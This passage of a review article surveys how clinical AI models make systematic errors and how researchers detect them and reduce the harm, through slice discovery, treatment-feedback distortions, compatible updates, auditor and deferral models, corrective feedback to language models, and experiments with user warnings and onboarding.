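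In the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, the odds of a diagnosis of major depression were about six times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and almost ten times as high for Latino patients. The odds of an anorexia diagnosis were nearly three times as high for Asian patients as for White patients, and less than half as high for women as for men. McCalla and colleagues describe these odds ratios as differences in likelihood, which overstates the differences between groups. If 40% of White patients were diagnosed with depression, six times the odds would mean that about 80% of Black patients were, which is only twice the rate.

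These shifts recur across thousands of answers, so they are systematic, but they are not error rates. Because the ambiguous descriptions have no correct diagnosis, the study cannot show which group the models diagnosed more accurately. It does show that a test made up only of textbook cases would have missed the shifts.

### Searching for unknown patterns

In all of these studies, the researchers chose the subgroups in advance. Researchers can compare age groups because hospitals record age, but many error patterns depend on features that nobody has recorded. For example, some models that detect collapsed lungs on X-rays rely on the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. These models often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who may still be waiting for treatment. A hospital's database may not record which X-rays show a drain, so researchers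 can't calculate the error rate for each group from the database alone.

Slice-discovery methods search for such subgroups, which researchers call slices, automatically. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a widely tested example. It needs a set of cases with known answers and the model's output for each one, but no access to the model's parameters. The search, followed by a check on new cases, has four steps:

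1. A separate neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that acts as a position on a map. Similar cases end up close together. Domino uses networks trained on both images and text, so a phrase such as "chest drain" also has a position on the map.
2. Domino sorts the cases into groups that are close together on the map and also share the same true answer and the same model output. One group might contain X-rays that look alike, show a collapsed lung and received the output "healthy".
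3. To describe a group, Domino takes its average position and subtracts the average position of all cases with the group's most common true answer, which leaves what is distinctive about the group. It then picks the phrase that best matches the result from a list of thousands.
4. Someone collects new cases that fit the description, including those the model gets right, and checks whether the model really does worse on them.

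The second step has to balance two aims, and Domino does this with a single setting, γ. It measures how well a case fits a group as:

P(position | group) × P(true answer | group)^γ × P(model's output | group)^γ

A high γ produces groups made up almost entirely of one type of error, though the cases in them may have nothing visible in common, while a low γ groups cases that look alike, even if the model may be right about many of them. Domino's approach of modelling positions and errors together comes from an earlier method, Spotlight.

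Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino, a method for finding subgroups on which a model does badly, in 1,235 situations where they already knew of such a subgroup. The data were everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The subgroup was rare in the training data, was often mislabeled, or was one for which a shortcut available to the model failed. Domino found the known subgroup in 36% of the situations, and earlier methods found it in no more than about a quarter. In the photographs, the phrase Domino ranked first to describe the subgroup was its name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of subgroup.

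Domino missed almost two-thirds of the known patterns. The true failure rate may be somewhat lower, because a trained model can have other weak subgroups, and finding one of those did not count as a success. However, the usual measure of success, precision-at-10, is the share of the ten most typical cases in a discovered group that belong to the known subgroup, so a method can score perfectly after finding only ten cases out of a subgroup of 500.

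Newer methods do better than Domino on the same kind of test. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports a method that beat Domino, Spotlight and PlaneSpot on all three types of subgroup in 886 public test situations. But *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that researchers still mostly measure precision among the top matches, because how much of a subgroup a method appears to find depends on the rule for matching discovered groups to subgroups. *CB-SLICE* (2026) also uses precision-at-10, along with a measure that covers the whole discovered group. *HiBug2* (2025) says that the field has no standard evaluation and that researchers often build their own datasets and make only limited comparisons. The newer scores are therefore weak evidence of how many unknown patterns a hospital would find in its own data.

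### False findings

Slice discovery can also report error patterns that do not exist. Suppose an analyst divides 2,000 cases into 40 groups of 50, and the model's true error rate is 10% in every group. On average, one group will show an error rate of 20% or more by chance. A method that groups errors together will produce many more such groups, so the fourth step is essential.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could correctly describe where a model fails. They gave 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. Some groups came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of the model's errors. The students described the kind of photograph on which they thought the model did badly. The researchers then collected other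 photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

The researchers could not check 44 of the 180 descriptions because they could not find 15 matching photographs for each. Among the rest, 73% of the descriptions for Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. The difference between PlaneSpot and the random errors was not statistically significant.

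Descriptions that fit the displayed photographs well were no more likely to be correct. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on Domino or PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the methods select photographs that the model got wrong. If a model fails on 15 of 200 photographs of giraffes behind fences, a method may display exactly those 15, and the viewer will wrongly conclude that fences are the problem. The students also often disagreed about the same photographs. The three who saw each group gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups and three different descriptions for 30%.

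The study was small and used everyday photographs, and radiologists reading X-rays might do better or worse. But a false pattern can do harm if a hospital passes it on to staff. In the previous section's worked example, each ordinary case that users wrongly take over from the model adds 0.08 errors on average, so a false warning that led them to take over 5,000 such cases would add about 400 errors.

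### When treatment changes the outcome

Studies of a model's outputs do not measure the decisions people make with those outputs. An alert can be correct but useless because the doctor has already acted, as with most of the correct alerts at Michigan. A false alert does little harm if a nurse quickly dismisses it. Once staff act on alerts, the model's accuracy also becomes hard to measure, because treatment can prevent the outcome the model predicted.

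The imaginary hospital from the first section illustrates this. Of its 1,000 patients, 100 would develop sepsis without treatment, and the model flags 80 of them along with 90 others. Suppose doctors respond to every alert and prevent sepsis in 40 of the 80. The records now show only 60 cases of sepsis, 40 of which the model flagged. Although the model has not changed, its apparent sensitivity falls from 80% to 67% and its apparent positive predictive value from 47% to 24%, because the 40 patients its alerts helped now count as false alarms.

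Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how treatment prompted by a model's alerts distorts measurements of the model's performance. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the positive predictive value by about 65%. A hospital that relied on these figures might retrain or abandon a model that was working well.

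They also derived a correction. For positive predictive value, it is:

true value = observed value − (change in the outcome rate caused by the model ÷ share of patients flagged)

In the imaginary hospital, the model lowers the sepsis rate by 4 percentage points and flags 17% of patients, so the correction adds about 24 points to the observed 24% and recovers the original 47%. A real hospital does not know how many cases its treatment prevented. It has to estimate the treatment's effect from records, and it cannot verify that it has allowed for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also works only for models that make one prediction per patient, so it cannot be used for a sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes.

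Measuring accuracy only in untreated patients does not solve the problem, because these are disproportionately the patients to whom the model gave low scores, as *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) explains. A hospital could withhold alerts for randomly selected patients, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes ethically difficult once the alerts are part of normal care.

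The distortion can also make a model look better than it is. The four-system study used the standard definition of sepsis, which requires doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. If an alert leads a doctor to order both, the patient may count as a sepsis case that the model predicted. The researchers acknowledged that this could have inflated their results, although the sepsis rate did not change after version 2 went live.

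Predictions are more dangerous when they lead doctors to withhold treatment. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die despite treatment, and doctors stop treating him as a result, his death makes the prediction look correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) warns that a higher AUC after deployment therefore does not necessarily indicate benefit, nor a lower one harm.

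Hospitals can avoid these distortions by running a model silently, so that it calculates scores but staff do not see them. Mass General Brigham and Tufts both did this in their evaluations. Silent testing works best before a model goes live. The four health systems could not test both versions silently because their staff already depended on the alerts. A silent test also cannot show whether staff would catch the model's mistakes, because they do not see the scores.

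## Computational tests of retraining, added checks and corrective feedback

A hospital or developer that finds an error pattern can retrain the model, or leave it frozen and add software that catches or corrects its errors. Researchers have tested these remedies mainly on stored data, using simulated users or decisions that clinicians had already made. This lets them compare many designs without risk to patients, but the results depend on assumptions about how staff would respond.

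### Updates that introduce new errors

As the first section noted, a more accurate version of a model can still make new errors on cases where users have learned to trust it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, define a type of update that avoids this. An update from an old version h₁ to a new version h₂ is locally compatible with a user's mental model if, for every input x:

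[m(x) and A(x, h₁(x))] ⇒ A(x, h₂(x))

Here, m(x) means that the user trusts the model on x, and A(x, u) means that u is the right action for x. The new version must be right wherever the user trusts the model and the old version was right. Developers rarely know when each user trusts the model, so Bansal and colleagues also define a stricter, globally compatible update, which stays right on every case the old version got right.

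A game they built shows why this matters. Players check objects on an assembly line with advice from a model. They earn 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lose 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They can instead check an object themselves, which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. Suppose the model is wrong on 20 of 100 objects, all of them blue squares. A player who has learned this accepts the advice on the other 80 and earns $3.20. An update then raises the model's accuracy from 80% to 85%, but its 15 errors all fall on red circles. A player who keeps the old habit accepts 65 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns only 20 cents. If the 15 errors had stayed among the blue squares, the player would still have earned $3.20.

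The result was similar when online workers played the game. Each judged 150 objects, and the model's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. Updates that introduced new errors left workers with lower scores than no update, while compatible updates raised their scores. Workers recovered as they learned the new error pattern, but they saw the result of every decision, whereas a doctor may wait weeks for an outcome or never learn it.

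Ordinary retraining often produces a model that gets wrong some cases its predecessor got right. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and its successor on 5,000, then calculated a compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one also gets right. If the old model got 80 cases right and the new one gets 65 of those right, for example, the score is 81%. For one type of model that predicts death in hospital, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the compatibility score was only 40%. Across three prediction tasks and two types of model, the scores ranged from 40% to 76%. AUC can rise even when the new model makes new errors, because AUC is calculated across all decision thresholds, while compatibility depends on the decisions made at the threshold in use. A model trained on 200 examples is unusually weak, so updates to commercial products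 may introduce fewer of these errors.

Developers can train a model to be more compatible. Training normally minimises a loss, L, which grows as the model's outputs move away from the right answers. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

total loss = L + λ × (L on cases that the old version got right)

With λ set to 1, an error on a case that the old version got right counts twice as much as the same error elsewhere. In the tests, higher values of λ made updates more compatible. The first gains in compatibility reduced performance only slightly, but later gains reduced it more. A manufacturer could set a minimum compatibility score in a predetermined change control plan, through which the FDA approves changes to a model in advance.

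Users still need to hear about a compatible update. In the earlier worked example, users who decide alone on all 5,000 cases in the weak subgroup make 1,000 errors. If an update cut the model's error rate in that subgroup from 60% to 2%, following the model would produce only 100 errors, but users who did not know about the update would keep deciding alone and make 1,000.

### Retraining on records that the model has changed

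As the previous section described, treatment prompted by an alert can make a correct alert look false. If a developer retrains the model on the resulting records, it learns to underestimate the risk. Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of test results used to die, and that alerts now help doctors save 20 of those 60. The records now contain only 40 deaths, so the retrained model gives the next such patient a lower score, even though an untreated patient would be in as much danger as before.

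*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated this process with data on 130,000 patients from two US hospital systems. *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the study in October 2023.

In the first of three scenarios, a developer repeatedly retrains a model that predicts death after admission to intensive care. Vaid and colleagues split the data into ten periods, trained the model on one and simulated its use in the next. To represent successful treatment, they changed a set share of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, then retrained the model on the altered records. After each retraining, they reset the threshold to keep sensitivity at 90%.

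Even when only 5% of correct alerts prevented a death, one retraining left the model with an AUC of 0.74 and a specificity of 27%. If the alerts had not changed the records by preventing deaths, the figures would have been 0.82 and 44%. Among 1,000 patients who would survive, that means 730 false alarms instead of 560. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, the published study found that the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. These losses are relative, so a specificity of 27% instead of 44% is a 39% loss.

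Results after a single retraining are probably noisy, because performance varied widely between periods. Across all retrainings, specificity averaged 60% with unaltered records, 48% when 5% of correct alerts prevented a death, and 41% when 50% did.

In the second scenario, a hospital uses one model to predict kidney injury, and a developer later trains another to predict death. Because kidney injury can lead to death, preventing it also changes which deaths appear in the new model's training data. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity before anyone had used it.

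In the third scenario, the hospital uses both models at once. When staff act on one prediction, the patient's condition changes and the other prediction may no longer apply. This reduced the models' effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, depending on how often staff acted on the predictions. Freezing both models would not prevent this loss, because it does not come from retraining.

Vaid and colleagues tried to repair the training data by either marking or removing the patients whose care a prediction had changed. Neither method fully restored the lost performance, and both require hospitals to record when staff act on a prediction. Without such records, a developer might have to discard every patient the model had flagged, which would leave few examples of serious illness. Models that diagnose an existing condition avoid the problem of prevented outcomes, because treatment cannot change what a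 patient already had.

Never retraining would leave the model exposed to drift. The researchers recommend that developers simulate their updating strategy at each hospital before using it.

### Second models that correct or hide errors

A developer who cannot retrain a model can instead train a second one to recognise its likely errors. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) added two small models to a frozen image classifier. Both receive only the probabilities the classifier assigns to each diagnosis. One estimates whether the classifier's answer is wrong. If it probably is, the other estimates whether the error is severe, meaning the classifier confused benign with malignant tissue. If the error is judged severe, a fixed rule replaces a malignant diagnosis with the most probable benign one, or the reverse.

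The table shows the number of severe errors before and after correction in the two medical tests.

| Test | All severe errors | Benign called malignant | Malignant called benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 1,512 images | 220 → 145 | 153 → 75 | 67 → 70 |
| Prostate tissue, 2,122 images | 191 → 167 | 55 → 52 | 136 → 115 |

Severe errors fell by 34% in the skin test, entirely because there were fewer false alarms. Missed cancers rose by three, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. In the prostate test, most of the improvement came from finding more cancers. A hospital therefore needs separate figures for missed cancers and false alarms, because a missed cancer usually does far more harm.

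The skin result also looks less impressive when compared with a simpler alternative. Correction raised the share of lesions that the classifier correctly identified as benign or malignant from 85.5% to 90.4%. A model of the same design, trained only to separate benign from malignant lesions, reached 89.4% without correction.

About a third of the skin diagnoses that the error detector flagged as wrong were correct, as were half of the prostate diagnoses it flagged. The detector also depends on the classifier assigning different probabilities when it is wrong than when it is right. If a shortcut leads the classifier to give a wrong diagnosis a high probability, the probabilities may look the same as for a correct diagnosis, and the detector will then miss the error.

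A second model can also hide doubtful predictions and leave the decision to the clinician. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated this for emergency departments at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and a hospital in Boston. The models predicted which arriving patients would die or need intensive care, and which patients would return within 30 days of discharge. The clinicians' original decisions came from hospital records.

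Brown and colleagues then assumed that clinicians would change a decision only if the model predicted a worse outcome than they had expected. In those cases, the simulated clinicians always changed the decision for certain patients, such as elderly people and those taking many medicines, and changed it 20% of the time for others. The table gives the AUC for each arrangement, with a range where the three auditor models' results differed.

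| Task and hospital | Clinicians alone | Model alone | Clinicians shown every prediction | Clinicians with an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |
| Arrival, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Arrival, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |

At discharge, the clinicians were more accurate than the model, and the auditors kept many of its wrong predictions from them. The model was more accurate on arrival, where the auditors hid predictions that would have helped. With the best auditor, results in all four cases were close to those of clinicians working alone. The largest gain over clinicians alone was 0.012, and at discharge in Boston, clinicians did better without a model.

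Brown and colleagues warn that real clinicians may also trust the remaining predictions too much if they learn that the auditor hides likely errors. If nobody updates the auditor, new errors could then reach clinicians who have stopped checking for them.

### Rules that send cases to clinicians

A rule that hands cases over to clinicians, like a warning, helps only if they do better on those cases than the model. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does badly on unpigmented melanomas, which the doctor may be even worse at recognising.

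Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, take both error rates into account. Their system, CoDoC, works with a locked model and uses only its score:

1. Developers collect past cases with the model's score, the clinician's decision and the confirmed diagnosis.
2. For each level of the score, CoDoC estimates how often the model and the clinicians are right, separately for patients with and without the disease. It smooths these estimates, because few cases share any particular score.
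3. Developers choose how much weight to give to sensitivity and how much to specificity.
4. CoDoC then sends cases to clinicians at the score levels where they do better by this measure. It uses the model's answer for the rest.

The largest test covered mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had cancer. Two radiologists normally read each image there, sometimes with a third opinion. This process had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. At one setting, CoDoC reached a sensitivity of 68.3% and a specificity of 96.9%. At another, it raised sensitivity to 71.0% but lowered specificity to 95.1%, which would mean finding about 14 more cancers and calling back about 250 more healthy women. CoDoC also reduced the number of human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case, so in most cases no radiologist would have a chance to notice a cancer the model had missed.

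CoDoC can compensate for some systematic errors without data identifying the affected subgroup. In women over 70, the mammography model had lower specificity than the radiologists. CoDoC sent more of these women's images to radiologists, although it had no information about age. This recovered much of the lost specificity, but CoDoC still did not outperform the radiologists for this age group.

The benefit depends on clinicians and the model having different strengths. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested five commercial systems that select people for tuberculosis testing from chest X-rays in Bangladesh. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of them but did not help the other two. To test whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers fitted a very flexible one directly to the test cases, which gives it an unfair advantage. Even that rule produced almost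 no improvement. A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before it introduces deferral.

These tests used readings that radiologists had made without CoDoC, but knowing that a model has declined to answer may change a clinician's decision. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an experiment with 259 clinicians, found that withholding potentially harmful predictions reduced the effects of automation bias but increased false negatives. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) similarly concludes that deferral moves errors instead of removing them.

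### Fixed rules

A hospital can also use a fixed rule that requires no second model, such as sending every case with a score between two thresholds to a clinician. Dvijotham and colleagues found that such a rule did almost as well as CoDoC when they chose the thresholds using many past cases. With fewer than about 1,000 cases, many pairs of thresholds fitted the past data equally well, and the chosen pair did worse on new patients.

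Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates tested an even simpler rule, which flags any answer whose top probability is below the average. On skin lesions, the rule caught about 72% of the classifier's errors and their learned detector caught about 39%, as calculated from their published figures. However, 55% of the answers the rule flagged were right, compared with about a third of those the detector flagged. The rule would therefore be more useful for choosing images for a doctor to review, where a false flag only takes up time, than for changing diagnoses automatically. Like the detector, it misses errors the classifier makes confidently.

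A rule based on the error pattern can catch errors that the model makes with high confidence. In the earlier worked example, software that sent all 5,000 subgroup cases to clinicians would reduce total errors from 4,900 to 2,900, provided the clinicians decided without the model's advice. Staff would not have to recognise the subgroup, but the software can apply such a rule only if the hospital records the relevant feature. A rule for "patients over 70" is easy to write, while one for "X-rays without a chest drain" may need another model to find the drains, and that model would make errors of its own.

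### Corrective feedback during a case

With a language model, a clinician can point out an error and ask for a new answer. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, tested how well this works. They replayed 300 cases, most from hospital cardiology departments, to a group of AI systems. At each step, each system received only the information available by then, recommended tests and treatment, and advised whether to discharge the patient. Clinicians scored a sample of the results.

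Checking only the final diagnosis would often have missed earlier errors. In cases from a Chinese hospital where the system reached an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one recommendation that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest system tested, reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of cases, but 35.2% of those cases included a potentially harmful recommendation of this kind.

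Chen and colleagues then resumed cases from the first error, using different kinds of feedback. A bare rejection told the system that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider. A structured correction explained the problem, the right action and the reason for it. Clinicians assessed the results for 150 first errors.

| Outcome | After a bare rejection | After a structured correction |
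|---|---|---|
| The next decision no longer contained the original error | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| The next decision was also clinically defensible and not potentially unsafe | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| A new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem appeared within two decisions | 19.7% | 30.2% |

The content of the correction mattered more than its format, since the same information in ordinary prose resolved 72.6% of errors. To give the more effective feedback, a user has to know the right decision. A user who knows only that a model tends to err on a certain kind of case can do little more than reject its answer.

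Even after a structured correction, only 39.6% of events ended in a safe recovery, meaning the error was gone, the next decision was defensible and no new potentially unsafe problem appeared within two decisions. The corrections themselves rarely introduced a risk. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that systems kept relying on a correction after new test results had made it out of date. For example, a system that a doctor had correctly told to recommend a blood thinner might repeat that advice the next day despite new signs of bleeding. In the audit, claims that the current evidence did not support made up 21% of the new unsafe problems after structured corrections and 13% after bare rejections.

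The difference in new problems is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 19.1 percentage points and clinicians often disagree about what counts as potentially harmful. When ten of them rated the same 50 errors in a pilot study, their agreement was only slightly better than chance. Automated judging would not remove this uncertainty, because a language model rated 50% of the same kinds of decision potentially unsafe, while clinicians rated 23.5% that way.

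Each correction in this test applied only to the case in which the system received it. A frozen model can make the same error with the next patient unless someone stores the correction, for instance in the standing prompt. The model would also use a stored correction for patients whose circumstances differ from the original patient's, so whoever stores it has to specify when it applies and remove it when it no longer does.

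## Experiments that tell users where a model errs

A hospital that cannot repair a frozen model or filter its output can still tell staff which cases the model tends to get wrong. In the earlier worked example, this warning reduced errors only when users recognised the cases it covered, kept following the model on most others and did better than the model on the cases they took over. Several experiments have tested whether people meet these conditions. Most participants were online workers doing everyday tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about trained staff.

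### Which patterns people can learn

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what makes a model's error pattern easy for users to learn. They use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a model gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Users have to guess where this boundary lies based on the features they can see, which may differ from the ones the model uses.

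In their account, the boundary's parsimony and stochasticity matter most. A boundary is parsimonious if it takes few words to describe, so "older patients with high blood pressure" is more parsimonious than "older patients with high blood pressure or younger patients with low blood pressure". It is stochastic if the description fits some cases that the model gets right or leaves out some that it gets wrong. This can happen because the user cannot see a feature that affects the model's answer, or because the outcome itself is partly unpredictable.

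The experiments used the assembly-line game from the previous section but did not update the model. Players saw objects that differed in features such as colour, size and shape, and nobody told them which objects the model got wrong. The rule for what counted as a defect was random, so players could not learn to do the job themselves. They could only learn when to accept the model's advice and when to press the button that checked the object for them. Each version of the game had 25 players.

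Players improved with practice, though not smoothly. One player's AI model always failed on small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, she started overriding the advice on small red circles but kept accepting it on small blue ones. She then learned to override those too, made another mistake on a red one, and realised that colour did not matter. Bansal and colleagues call a mental model like her early one over-fitted, because it covered too few cases. If she had distrusted the advice on every small object, her mental model would have been over-generalised.

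Players scored higher when the model failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on either of two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose, because players had more possible patterns to consider.

Players did worse when the model also erred outside the pattern. In three versions of the game, the model erred on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects inside the pattern and on none outside it, and the share of players who chose the best action rose over time towards 100%. In a fourth version, the model erred on 85% of the objects inside the pattern and 15% of those outside it, and the share stayed close to 50%.

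The payments may explain part of that last result. One wrong acceptance cancels the earnings from four right ones, and accepting advice that is wrong with probability *p* earns an average of 4 − 20*p* cents. In the fourth version, that average is only 1 cent for objects outside the pattern, so a cautious player who always pressed the button lost little. Still, most deployed models make some errors outside any pattern that staff could describe, so the fourth version is the most realistic.

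The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of players from each version to exclude people who were not trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it was. Players had to work out the error pattern from the results of many decisions, and telling users about it in advance could spare them that work. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) points out that few studies have compared different patterns of AI errors, so researchers still know little about which patterns users handle best.

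### Behaviour descriptions

A behaviour description is a short statement of how a model performs on a named subgroup. Cabrera and colleagues tested such descriptions with 225 online workers across three tasks. In each task, a simulated AI did badly on two subgroups.

| Task | Subgroup where the AI was 40% accurate | Subgroup where the AI was 20% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a hotel review is genuine | Reviews of fewer than 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
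| Identify one of ten types of scene in a satellite image | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Identify one of ten bird species | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw the AI's answers, and 25 saw the AI's answers with behaviour descriptions. Everyone judged 30 cases: 20 were a general mix, and five came from each of two weak subgroups. The AI got 19 of the 20 general cases right, two of the five in one subgroup and one of the five in the other. The descriptions appeared only on the ten subgroup cases and gave the AI's accuracy on that type of case or, for images, how often it confused the two classes.

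Each description appeared beside the case it applied to, so participants did not have to recognise the subgroup themselves. This made the warnings easy to apply. Staff who learned about the same pattern from a memo or training session would have to spot each case themselves.

People who saw descriptions were more accurate than people working alone in two of the three tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 6 to 22 percentage points for hotel reviews and 0 to 16 points for birds. With satellite images, the three groups did about equally well. The overall difference between people who had the AI with descriptions and people who had the AI without them was not statistically significant in any task. Groups of 25 are too small to rule out a useful effect, but the evidence that descriptions help beyond the AI's answers is weaker than the comparison with people working alone suggests.

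On the general cases, both groups with an AI did better than people working alone in all three tasks. On the subgroup cases, where the descriptions appeared, only woodpeckers showed a clear difference among the six subgroups. People who saw just the AI's answers did worse there than people with no AI, because they accepted its mistakes. People who also saw the description did not do worse than people with no AI.

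Much of the improvement over people working alone therefore came from cases without a description. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that when people are told the AI errs in a few named subgroups, they see it as more reliable elsewhere and follow it more. This would help, since the AI was 95% accurate on those other cases. But the significant differences they report for those cases are relative to people working alone, so the experiment does not show that descriptions increased reliance.

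### Why descriptions often failed to correct errors

People working alone judged only 56% of the hotel reviews correctly, barely better than guessing. Cabrera and colleagues think participants who read that the AI was probably wrong still did not know whether to override it. Yet a review had only two possible labels, so participants could have reversed the AI's answer in both weak subgroups and accepted it everywhere else. They would then have got 26 of 30 reviews right, or 87%. On average, they scored below the 73% they would have got by always following the AI.

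A better description might have told them to choose the opposite answer. The woodpecker description nearly did this, because it named the two species the AI confused, so participants knew which other species to consider. Cabrera and colleagues recommend "actionable" descriptions, which help users decide both whether to override the AI and what to do instead. They also recommend keeping descriptions short and limiting them to common or serious errors, because people start to ignore warnings when they see too many.

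People needed little help with the satellite images. They were about 90% accurate on their own and corrected the AI's mistakes in the weak subgroups without any description of those mistakes.

A false accuracy figure could also have affected the size of the benefit. The researchers told everyone who worked with the AI that it was 90% accurate, although it was 73% accurate on the 30 cases, because a session with a truly 90% accurate AI and two very weak subgroups would have been too long. The descriptions partly corrected the false figure for one of the two AI groups, so they might add less for users who start with an accurate idea of the model.

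Descriptions may also help people learn faster. In the groups that saw them, accuracy rose by about 0.6 percentage points per case for reviews and 0.3 for birds. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result is only suggestive. They found no difference in how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or how likely they were to use it again. A hospital that relied on a satisfaction survey could therefore miss a change in how well staff use a model.

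### Accuracy on similar cases

The descriptions in that experiment always pointed to cases where the AI did badly. A system could instead show its accuracy on similar cases every time it gives an answer. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 people, who worked with an AI that was right 80% of the time to judge whether individuals in California earned more than $80,000 a year.

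To find the AI's weak areas, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict whether the AI's answers would be right. A decision tree sorts cases into groups of similar ones using a series of simple questions, such as whether someone is over a certain age. Participants saw the AI's answer alongside its accuracy for the relevant group. The tree's predictions of whether the AI was right were correct only 66% of the time.

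| What participants saw | Average accuracy over 40 decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

People in the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. However, Behzad and colleagues recruited that comparison group separately instead of assigning people to it at random, and they did not test whether the extra information improved scores compared with the AI's answer alone. People who saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases averaged 32.6 correct decisions out of 40, while someone who always followed the AI would have got 32 right.

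The study gives clearer evidence of how seeing the AI's accuracy on similar cases changed people's behaviour. The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 cases. The researchers chose four where this accuracy figure was below the AI's average, which was a useful warning, and four where it was misleadingly high. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, people who also saw the figure had about 45% lower odds of following a wrong answer when the figure was low and about 88% higher odds when it was high. Across all eight wrong answers, the odds did not change significantly. Showing the AI's confidence had similar effects.

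Users who know that a model is 95% accurate on a subgroup become less likely to catch the errors it still makes there. Telling them where the model does well is usually worthwhile if they would otherwise reject many correct answers. But it can do more harm than good if the remaining errors are dangerous, such as a missed cancer.

### Onboarding

Users can also learn error patterns before they start work. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a training session, which they call onboarding, and a method for producing its content automatically. Their method looks for cases where people use the AI badly, which are not always the cases where it errs most. If users already ignore the AI on blurred photographs, for example, a lesson telling them to do so is of little use. The method has four steps:

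1. People do the task both with and without the AI. The researchers record their answers and whether they accept the AI's answer.
2. An algorithm places the cases on a map of similarity, as Domino does, and looks for regions where following one rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would reduce errors compared with what people do already.
3. A language model describes each region in words. The algorithm then finds cases outside the region that fit the description and cases inside that do not, and the language model uses them to write a better one.
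4. New users take a lesson on each region.

In the second step, the algorithm calculates the benefit of teaching a rule for a region as:

gain = errors under users' present habits − errors if they followed the rule

In an example from the third step that used road images, the first description was of a highway at night in various kinds of weather. It didn't mention that the road was empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when cars were present. After two rounds of correction, the description referred to a "clear and uncongested highway" at night.

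In each lesson, the user first judges an example while seeing the AI's answer, then finds out whether they and the AI were right. Next, the user reads a description of the region, the recommended rule, and how accurate people and the AI are in that region. The user can also look through more examples. At the end, users repeat the lessons whose examples they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in deliberately blurred road images. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, with help from the language model GPT-3.5-turbo. Some people also saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI whenever a case fell into one of the regions.

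| Condition | Accuracy on road images | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
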